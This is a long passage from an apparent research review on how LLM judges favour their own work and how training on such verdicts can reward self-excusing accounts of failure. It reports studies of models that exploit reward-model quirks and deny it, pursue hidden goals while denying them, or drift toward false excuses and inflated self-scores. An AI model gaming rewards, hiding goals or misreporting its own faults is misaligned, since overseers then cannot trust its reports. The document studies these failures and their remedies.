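The formats above only imply who wrote the patch, but an experimenter can also tell the judge directly, truthfully or not. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using work that contained no prose by the models. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences, such as descriptions of a character or an event, and repeated this 30 times. Even without prose, the selections reflected the models' tastes, and a simple classifier could identify the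 model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The models first scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the others'. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for each judge's severity and each selection's quality, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

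This result depends partly on excluding two judges, because the same analysis with all ten found a significant self-preference of 0.18 points. A different analysis of all ten, which allowed self-preference to vary by judge, again found no significant self-preference on average. But the judges differed widely, so individual models may still have favoured or undervalued their own selections.

In the second experiment, the researchers paired a judge's own selection with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally when it wasn't told who made either one. They then presented each selection as "your own selection" in some trials and as the work of "another language model" in others. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when they were labeled as the judge's own. The real author made no detectable difference (0.02 points), and the label had the same effect whether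 it was true or false.

All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, but the gap arose in different ways. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but by less when the work was labelled as its own. The comparison with blind scores is less reliable than the comparison between labels, because any remark about authorship might change how a judge scores, and the experiment had no neutral remark to test this.

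In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues told judges that an insecure patch was their own, told them that another model had written it, or did not mention its author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another on a scale of 0 to 10, so they concluded that such statements have little effect. Their study and Chae and colleagues' differ more on whether to call the effect large than on its size. Half a point is 5% of Khullar and colleagues' scale, and the 0.43 points that Chae and colleagues reported is about 7% of a scale from 1 to 7. Khullar and colleagues were comparing the effect with the much larger one of placing a patch in the model's own turn, which Chae and colleagues did not test.

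The type of task probably matters too. A judge can look for a security flaw in a patch, but nobody can check which 20 ingredients make the best story, so a label can influence the score more in the story task. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. The researchers did not test tasks with checkable answers.

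A judge can check some explanations of failure against evidence, such as a log showing that a file was missing. It has less to check when it must decide whether an ambiguous request excuses a wrong guess, so a label saying whose work it is may influence it more. The models that blamed an agent less when a prompt cast them as that agent were judging cases of this second kind.

### Errors that a model leaves standing

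A rating records what a judge thinks of a piece of work, but someone investigating a failure also needs to know where the mistake is. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error less often when it seems to be theirs. For example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the answer "3" appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then continues, and a separate judge checks whether it reaches the right answer. The blind spot is the proportion of its ability to correct the error that the model loses when the error is in its own reply:

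blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is in the model's own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning, over tasks that ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had small or negative blind spots.

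The models usually knew enough to correct these errors, because they did so when the user made them. But the models responded to a user's error in a new reply, whereas they had to continue the reply that contained their own error. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of this difference from that of apparent authorship.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models more directly to find an error. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and kept only the problems on which the model carried on without correcting it. They then told the model to check its reasoning and name any wrong step. In some trials the claim appeared only in the reasoning, while in others they also copied it exactly into a user's message, a tool's output or a note marked as memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and problem type,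 with 30 problems in each.

Moving a copy outside the reasoning made models much more likely to say the claim was wrong. In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside source produced a significant increase, and the most effective one raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the other three, the models already named the error in more than half the trials when it appeared only in their reasoning.

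Naming the error and solving the problem turned out to be quite different. For two large open models, the researchers also checked the final answers to the mathematics problems:

| Where the false claim appears | Qwen2.5-72B names the error | Qwen2.5-72B answers correctly | Llama-3.3-70B names the error | Llama-3.3-70B answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in its own reasoning | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
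| Also in a user's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Also in a tool's output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Also in a note marked as memory | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Llama never named the false claim when it appeared only in its own reasoning, yet it reached the right answer 70% of the time, apparently by reworking the problem without comment. None of the differences in final answers from the first row is statistically significant. The copying would therefore do little for a user who wants only the answer, but it would greatly help someone who later reads the record to find out what went wrong, because a silent correction leaves the false claim there unmarked.

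Qwen named the error in 70.0% of trials when the claim was copied into a memory note, but in only 23.3% when Chen and colleagues placed the second copy inside Qwen's own reasoning. This suggests that the note did not help only by repeating the claim or putting it near the end of the conversation. A general warning that Qwen's earlier thoughts might contain errors reduced the rate to 3.3%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models lack "addressability", meaning that they can check a claim in their own reasoning but have not learned to single it out and reject it. They attribute this to the role under which the claim appears, but their controls suggest that the label's meaning matters at least as much as the formal role. Putting plain tags around the copied claim, with no special role, raised Qwen's rate to 40.0%. The rate was only 30.0% with a system message that used a nonsense tag, but 70.0%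 when the same kind of message used the word "memory".

### Commitment, roles and resemblance

Three things might explain why a model's verdict changes when the work appears to be its own. The model may stick to an answer it has already given. It may have learned to treat the assistant's turns differently from everyone else's. Or it may judge text differently when the text resembles its own.

A person remembers making a decision, but a language model does the same computation on the same text in the same position whether it wrote the text or someone pasted it in. So a model can be committed to an earlier answer only if something in the conversation marks that answer as its own.

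Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for such a commitment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. Before its final choice, Gemma saw either its own first answer or "xx" in its place. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%.

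Simple copying does not explain this. In another test, the researchers replaced the model's answer to a very easy question with a wrong one, and the model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. When they said that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, Gemma changed its answer about as often as when it saw no answer (33.2% and 31.3%). A similar model's answer should be at least as informative as Gemma's own, since Gemma already had the knowledge that produced its own answer. Gemma therefore seems to keep its own answer more often just to be consistent. This is also the second case in which a plain statement about authorship had a large effect, again with a question that the model could not easily check.

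Learned roles explain the experiments on errors better. In the experiments by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues, the models overlooked planted errors that they had not made themselves. Tsui also found a plausible source for the habit in training data. In five common datasets for training assistants, the typical reply contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might begin a correction, compared with 30 and 170 in two datasets of reasoning by models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

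Tsui then looked at how two small models represent the role internally. He measured the average difference in their activity between an error in the model's reply and the same error in the user's message, then subtracted that difference as the models processed their own errors. They corrected more errors, while a random change of the same size generally had little effect. This is causal evidence that the role matters, but the role isn't the whole mechanism. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% across the 14 models, yet it hardly changed the activity associated with the role in the two models he examined.

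Khullar and colleagues found that another model's patch mostly did not get a more favorable rating when it was placed in an assistant turn, which suggests that resemblance to the judge's own work matters as well as the role. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can partly tell their own earlier text from inserted text, with style as a major cue, and that some claim successful coding runs as their own more readily than failed ones.

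A model can also react to its own text without saying that it recognises it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token. If p is the probability of each possible token, then

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Five models each read answers by all five to the same 20 prompts, and every model was least uncertain when it read its own. In the largest models the gap was between 0.1 and 0.4 units, equivalent to about 10% to 33% fewer plausible next tokens. In a closer study of Llama-3.1-70B, both its own text and the assistant's role lowered uncertainty, and the gap between its own text and other models' was widest in an assistant turn. The same model showed no such gap before its training as an assistant. G. and Lindsey show that assistant training can make a model sensitive both to its own text and to the assistant's role,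 though lower uncertainty is not the same as a kinder verdict.

Resemblance alone cannot explain self-attribution bias. A model's patch resembles its own writing just as much in a fresh context, but the model does not rate it more leniently there. The bias in code ratings seems to occur only when the text resembles the model's own and also appears in the model's own turn. For other effects, one cue is enough. Models overlook planted errors in text placed in their own turn, and a label alone shifts their scores on matters of taste. These may be separate biases that work in the same direction. If so, a remedy for one might leave the others unchanged.

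### What a fresh context can repair

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the work into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. This removes the model's own turn and any visible commitment, although the text still resembles the model's writing. In their tests of code correctness, this change alone restored the area under the curve to 0.99.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found a less certain benefit when reviewers had to find faults and not just rate the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of reported faults that are real) with recall (the share of real faults that the reviewer reports):

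F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single self-review could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed a significant advantage over both. Song withdrew the broader claim after finding that one run of the single self-review had unverifiable records, and that excluding it made the difference much smaller. A second review is still better done in a new session.

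Planted errors may also understate the benefit. The model had written the work but not the mistakes, so the review was partly off-policy, and Khullar and colleagues found little bias in that case. A fairer test would use the model's own mistakes.

Tsui tried this with models' own mistakes in mathematics and factual answers. When the mistake appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had previously left uncorrected. This is much less encouraging than the 0.99 for code, but the tasks differ. Khullar and colleagues' judges only had to rate bad patches below good ones, while Tsui's models had to find the right answer. They may not have known it when they made the mistake, and a fresh context cannot supply missing knowledge, even if it removes a reason for leniency.

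## What happens when the verdict feeds back into training

If a judge is too lenient about one failure, someone can still investigate and correct the record, but this is harder once developers train the model on the judge's scores. The model writes an account of its error, the judge scores it, and training makes accounts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If accounts that excuse the model score higher on average, training alone will lead the model to write more of them, whether or not they are true.

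### A slight advantage over forty rounds

Take the agent from the earlier example, which excused itself in 24 of the 60 failures it had caused and in 36 of the 40 it had not. Suppose a judge that cannot tell true accounts from false ones gives excuses an average score of 0.66 and admissions 0.60. Each round of training then makes the two kinds of account more or less common in proportion to their scores, so for every failure

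new odds of an excuse = old odds × (0.66 / 0.60)

The odds grow by only 10% a round, but after 20 rounds they are 6.7 times as high.

| Rounds of training | False excuses (of 60) | True excuses (of 40) | Accounts that are right (of 100) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 36 | 72 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 38 | 38 | 60 | 0.646 |
| 20 | 49 | 39 | 50 | 0.653 |
| 40 | 58 | 40 | 42 | 0.659 |

The average score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the scores would think the agent was improving. Eventually the agent would deny fault for every failure and be right only about the 40 it did not cause.

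A judge can favour excuses without having this effect if it spots false accounts well enough that its penalty for them is larger than its bonus for excuses. If it takes 0.10 off every false account, a false excuse scores 0.56 and a true admission 0.60, so false excuses become rarer. If it takes off only 0.03, a false excuse scores 0.63, so false excuses still become more common.

The example treats each failure separately, but real training changes one set of weights that the model uses for everything. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how wrong scores affect the direction in which training moves a model, using the cosine of the angle between the changes that wrong and correct scores would produce. A cosine of 1 means the two changes have the same direction, and a negative cosine means that training pushes the model away from correct answers. They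 reversed the same share of correct scores either at random or by a rule that favoured short answers.

| Share of scores reversed | Cosine, reversed at random | Cosine, reversed by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push estimates slightly above 1. Errors that followed a rule added up, but random errors hardly mattered because they cancelled out across the many questions in each update. A question's own score accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

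A judge that favours excuses follows a rule of this kind, so its errors should also add up, although Wilson and colleagues did not test explanations of failure. It is less clear how much harm this would do, because an ordinary reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) also favours certain kinds of answer on every question, and its cosine was still 0.98.

### When nobody can check a finding of no fault

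A report of a fault is usually easier to check than a report of no fault, because the reviewer can point to the fault. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how this difference affects training. Their models reviewed short Python functions, some with a planted bug. A model could call a function buggy and give an input meant to make it fail. A program checked the input, and the model received a reward of r if the function failed. The model could instead call the function correct, which tests can never fully confirm, and receive b without any check.

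If a share p of the model's inputs work, reporting a real bug earns pr on average, while keeping quiet about it always earns b. Honesty should therefore survive if

pr / b > 1

One model's inputs worked 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a proven bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a verdict of no bug. The researchers tried seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended in a collapse of honesty, which they defined as the honest verdict in 20% or fewer of the cases where bluffing was possible.

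Some runs just below the threshold also recovered, because the model became better at proving its honest verdicts before it stopped giving them. The researchers tested this with logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95. In four runs, a checker rewarded valid proofs, and honesty fell at first but recovered to between 68% and 85%. In another four, honest verdicts earned the reward at random, with the probability fixed at its starting value, so improving the proofs didn't increase the reward, and honesty collapsed every time.

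Functions that really are correct add to the problem, because training rewards the verdict "correct" on them, which makes that verdict somewhat more likely on buggy functions too. Similarly, an agent whose failures often do have outside causes might learn to blame outside causes in general, even if its judge never rewards a false excuse more than a true admission.

Increasing the reward for reported faults works only up to a point. When pr was three times b, the two code models judged only 45% and 52% of correct functions to be correct. A developer who rewards admissions too generously could likewise train a model to report faults it does not have.

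Training changed what the models reported more than the information they held internally. Before training a model on one set of logic puzzles, the researchers fitted a simple classifier that read the correct verdict from the model's internal activity. The classifier could still do so after the model's honesty had dropped sharply.

### Rounds of self-refinement

A loop can distort a model's view of its own work even without training. In self-refinement, a model criticises its output, revises it, and keeps the revision if it gives it a higher score. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested this with six models on translation, writing and mathematics. They defined self-bias as

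bias = average of (the model's score − the true score)

They also measured skewness, which is 0 if the model overrates and underrates its work symmetrically and approaches 1 as the errors concentrate on one side. For translations from Yoruba to English, a graduate student supplied the true scores, on a scale from −25 to 0:

| Model | Bias at the start | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness at the start | Skewness after ten rounds |
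|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The translations did not measurably improve over the ten rounds. One source sentence was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as being about four previously non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. After two revisions, the translation still said the rats had diabetes, and "he added" had become "he elaborated". GPT-4's score for its own translation nevertheless rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

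Some of the growth would appear even with an unbiased judge, because keeping the highest-scoring version favours versions that the judge happens to overrate. In another test, models produced up to 32 translations of a sentence and picked their favourite. LLaMA2-7B's bias was 8.8 with one translation and 20.9 with 32. If all 32 were equally good and a fair judge's scores were typically off by 3 points in either direction, the highest score would still be about 6 points too high. A comparison with another judge's favourites would be needed to show how much of the rise is favouritism. Either way, a developer who trains a model on its own favourites will be training it on overrated work.

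Xu and colleagues found that outside feedback reduced the bias. A separate program compared each translation with a reference and gave the model the location and severity of each error, but not the correction. The models' translations then improved from round to round. Size also helped. The bias of the largest LLaMA2 model levelled off after about five rounds, while that of the two smaller ones kept growing.

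### Models that train on their own rewards

Later studies trained models on their own verdicts. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with different sources of reward and tested each version on six benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% |
| The model's judgement of its own answers | 13.4% |
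| A majority vote among its own answers | 33.0% |
| The combined votes of two models | 37.5% |
| The correct answers | 38.9% |

The model lost about half its original accuracy when it trained on its own judgement. Voting did much better, and two models that had each trained on different questions came close to the result of training on correct answers, although nobody supplied any. In a controlled test on arithmetic, the researchers kept the total error in the rewards constant and found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. If this also holds for explanations, a judge that is unsure about an excuse should withhold the reward.

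Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers became more persuasive, even to models from other developers. Rewarding the model for matching the correct answers instead removed the effect, so the cause was the judge's reward rather than the training method. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, approval rose without any gain in accuracy in only three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

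When told to work out each problem again, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the model's, it accepted 1.2%. For the reward, Zhou then used a stricter version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

This remedy depended on the judge being much better at the problems than the model it was judging. Zhou had made the model answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. The judge was the same model, but it could reason and solved 93% of the problems. A judge that commits to its own answer first will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, which is what happens when it has the same weakness that caused the failure. It is also much easier to check whether two numbers match than whether two explanations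 do.

When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it was right about 84% of the time, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 percentage points. A model that is rarely wrong has few wrong answers to make convincing, so this result offers little reassurance about an inquiry into failures, where the original answer was wrong every time.

According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), majority voting should help as long as the majority answer is better than the model's typical single answer. But *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding the majority answer drives the model towards certainty in the answer it already favours, right or wrong. Results from Wilson and colleagues suggest that voting can still work because the wrong votes on different questions have little in common and cancel out, though they followed training for only about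 20 steps.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model that had trained on science questions by majority vote for 846 steps answered 0 to both a question about dissolving sugar and one about the speed of a wheel, even though its working contained the right answers. Since all its attempts ended in 0, they agreed and earned the full reward. By then the errors were the same on every question, so they could no longer cancel out. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports a sharp decline under majority voting, and avoids it by including rephrased versions of the questions in the training.

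A model can also train on its own output without making its habits worse. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. When the new model simply imitated the text, the trait usually persisted or faded. It grew markedly in only 12 of the 270 trials that used documents instead of chat replies. Where traits grew under imitation, the text generally became less coherent.

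Traits grew reliably in a different setup, where training taught the model to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's and each round continued from the last round's weights. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow. None of the seven traits was a habit of making excuses, but the pattern is consistent with the invented example, where imitation alone would not change the odds of an excuse and only the difference in scores does. Restarting from the original model is therefore a plausible precaution for developers who must use a judge they do not fully trust.

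### A separate reward for the report

If training can give a model an incentive to make excuses, it may also be able to give it an incentive to admit faults. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a method called confessions, in which a model answers and then writes a separate report on its own conduct. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the reward for an honest report does not depend on how well the model did the task, and the reports missed few cases of misconduct.

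Another invented example shows why the separation matters. A model has cheated on a task and earned 1 point for it. It earns another point if a grader accepts its report of what it did. The grader accepts an honest admission 90% of the time and a false denial 60% of the time, so admitting the cheating earns 0.3 points more on average than denying it. Training will therefore favour admission if the model keeps its task point either way. If the model loses that point by admitting, it ends up 0.7 points worse off on average than if it had denied cheating, and training will favour denial.

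Separate rewards remove the penalty for confessing, but the incentive to confess still depends on the grader recognising false denials. If the grader also accepted false denials 90% of the time, the model would gain nothing by confessing. A grader that rated denials slightly more plausible than admissions would start the same drift towards excuses. Cheating also still earns as much reward as it did, so a developer has to act on the confessions to reduce it.

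### Practice at admitting mistakes

Researchers don't need such a grader if they plant the mistakes themselves. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two short conversations, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. In each conversation, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the reply was honest. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers, so it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

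They then tested it on long tasks with a secret goal. In one, the model had to book a group's travel using only American Airlines, even though that was far more expensive, and had instructions to keep this goal confidential. Ordinary GPT-4.1 denied having a secret goal every time. After the training, the model's answers distinguished runs with a secret goal from runs without one almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98 and false admissions in at most 1% of cases. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

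The training worked much less well when the model practised admitting wrong answers that the researchers had supplied and that it had not learned to produce. It then revealed none of the details on any task. To learn to admit mistakes, the model seems to need practice on its own. This on-policy case also matters for leniency.

The researchers also tried very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually by giving the same answer. Training it to correctly call those answers false removed most of the benefit, while training it to call them true, as it apparently believed, restored much of it. The method teaches a model to report what it believes, and a model cannot report a mistake it has not detected. Grading these reports only on the facts may therefore punish a model for sincerely reporting a false belief, or reward it for admitting a mistake it does not believe it made.

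The confessions are also of limited use to an investigator because they revealed what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. It achieved the secret goal in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. The goal was also written in the prompt, and a goal picked up in training might be harder for a model to describe. Part of the effect may come from the model obeying instructions less, since confessing meant breaking one. On a separate test in which a user contradicted the system prompt, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

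### A second persona with access to the first

Dietz and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, to report honestly on a model's answers. The adapter stays off while the model answers, so training it cannot change how the model behaves during the task. Afterwards, they switch it on and insert a short prompt, and the resulting "honest persona" marks the answer as a pass or a fail. The persona can draw on the model's internal activity as well as its words.

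They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit invented quirks in a reward model, such as higher scores for country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. Half of the test answers showed such a quirk.

| Reviewer | Quirks detected | Clean answers passed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered model itself | 0.0% | 100.0% | – |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 2.0 |
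| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 3.5 |

The persona was much better than the outside model at telling the two kinds of answer apart, so it was not simply more inclined to find fault. Some of the advantage may come from its training as a reviewer, which ordinary Llama did not have. The persona's result is also the best from several prompts and settings. But its reviews often named the invented quirks, which did not appear in its training examples. This is good evidence that it used knowledge from inside the altered model.

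Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the training reviews. The researchers gave each task to the model under review twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that encouraged misconduct, such as flattering an essay's author. Claude saw both sets of instructions and both answers before writing its review, so it had more information than an ordinary reader would. It could still only infer what the model had been aware of, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know what the model was thinking.

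That gap may explain the persona's main weakness. It was very poor at reporting made-up statistics unless its training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model can invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case it has no hidden knowledge to report. The persona was also open to manipulation, and an automated attacker that targeted it directly needed about four attempts on average to make it pass a harmful answer.

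The written reviews were more reliable than the verdicts. The persona often described accurately how it had exploited a quirk, but argued that this was legitimate in the circumstances and gave itself a pass. Training on the pass marks would reward those excuses, though a developer who read the reviews would have the evidence to overrule the verdicts.

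## Hiding authorship, changing the judge and pooling votes

A developer who suspects that a judge favours its own side can change what the judge reads, how it reaches a verdict, or which other judges vote. The easiest change is to move the work into a fresh conversation, but the text still reads like the judge's own writing. Rewording the text can make that style harder to recognise.

### Rewording the answer

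Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested rewording on multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles averaging 4,200 words. Two models each picked an option and gave a reason, then one of them judged which answer was correct. The researchers showed the judge the answers in both orders and discarded inconsistent verdicts. They focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, so that any vote for itself was a mistake.

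An outside model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Afterwards the judges chose the right answer a little more often, as these four show:

| Judge | Picks the right answer, original wording | With two words replaced | Recognises its own answers, original wording | With two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
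| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Rewording takes only one extra model call per answer, but three of the four judges still preferred their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mistral improved most, although it rarely recognised its own answers even before the rewording. This is hard to explain if rewording works by hiding the author.

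The edits might simply have made the judge's answers worse, so Mahbub and Feng ran two checks. The same edits affected judges' choices much less when the answers came from two other models, and 30 people who rated 500 answers before and after editing saw no difference in quality. Across all pairs with one correct answer, including those where the judge's own answer was correct, the effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 5.4% for Llama-3.1-8B to a loss of 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

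The researchers then tried to remove the differences in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers sounded like the judge. But the judges recognised their own answers more often and preferred their own wrong answers more strongly. Without differences in style, a judge can still tell which answer chose the option it would have chosen, and it tends to agree with that answer even when the option is wrong.

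Rewording an explanation of a failure may hide who wrote it, but not whom it blames. A judge that can identify the work as its own can still tell which explanation excuses it. To prevent that, a developer would also have to remove the signs of who did the work, and a long transcript contains many.

It is also uncertain how much favouritism there was to remove. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for judge uncertainty, which replaces the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer, to the same reading questions. Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often than for their own. If rewording makes those two judges more accurate, it probably doesn't do so by reducing a preference for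 their own answers.

### Subtracting a baseline and splitting the verdict

Another approach leaves the answers alone and estimates the bias so that someone can allow for it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The correction is

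bias = rate of choosing its own answer in both orders − rate of choosing a designated answer by another model in both orders

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose the designated one 43.4% of the time, so its bias was 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer only 19.3% of the time, which gave it a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no significant bias. Scoring the answers cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human ratings.

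The subtraction does not remove a judge's general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Each answer in a pair takes its turn as the designated one, so the second rate can never exceed 50%. Suppose a judge always chooses the longer answer and always writes the longest one itself. It will choose its own answer every time and the designated answer half the time, and the formula will give a bias of 50 points even if authorship plays no part. The subtraction does remove the effect of indecision, because both rates fall when a judge's choice changes with the order of the answers. Roytburg and colleagues used a different control, which looks at questions the judge itself got wrong. A correction to an average cannot show which individual verdicts were mistaken, so it is more useful for ranking models than for determining the cause of one failure.

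The same researchers also changed how the judge reaches its verdict. The judge picks the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that wins at least three wins overall. They reasoned that a familiar style may influence an overall impression but should affect a narrow question about accuracy less. In four models with a large bias, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat accounted for most of the reduction, with a fall of 69.9%, while the other three averaged less than 20%. The method needs only a new prompt and somewhat longer responses from the judge.

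The five questions would have to be different for an inquiry into a failure. A judge could say separately whether the request was ambiguous, whether the agent had the file it needed, and whether the test measured the right thing. This resembles Schweizer's technique, which removed the bias of people assigned to one side of a lawsuit, but nobody has shown that it works as well for a model judging its own failure.

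Asking the judge to reason step by step before it decides does not reliably reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes made the bias slightly worse. An earlier study had found that reasoning reduced self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues tested this with their control, the results were inconsistent, and Qwen judges tended to show more self-preference when they reasoned first.

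### Adjusting the judge from inside

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to change the judge's internal activity while it was judging. Llama-3.1-8B compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5, and a panel of three other models supplied the reference verdicts. The simpler of their two methods computes a steering vector, which is a fixed adjustment to the activity in one layer of the model:

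steering vector = average activity during unbiased verdicts − average activity during self-preferring verdicts

Adding a small multiple of this vector should push the judge away from favouring itself. The second method searches for a vector that makes the desired verdicts more likely. The researchers compared both with direct preference optimisation, a form of further training on pairs of better and worse responses. These are the results when nobody told the judge which summary was its own:

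| Method | Unjustified votes for itself corrected | Justified votes for itself overturned | Correct votes for the other summary overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Vector from search | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The other columns matter as much as the 97% in the first. Suppose a judge votes for itself 100 times and is right 60 times. The vector from averages corrects 39 of the 40 mistakes but also overturns 52 of the 60 correct votes, which leaves the judge right 47 times. Further training corrects only 20 mistakes but overturns just 7 correct votes, so the judge is right 73 times. The vector from search comes close, at 71, but it also reverses half of the judge's correct votes for the other summary. Steering in this form seems mainly to make the judge vote against its own summary, whether or not that summary is better.

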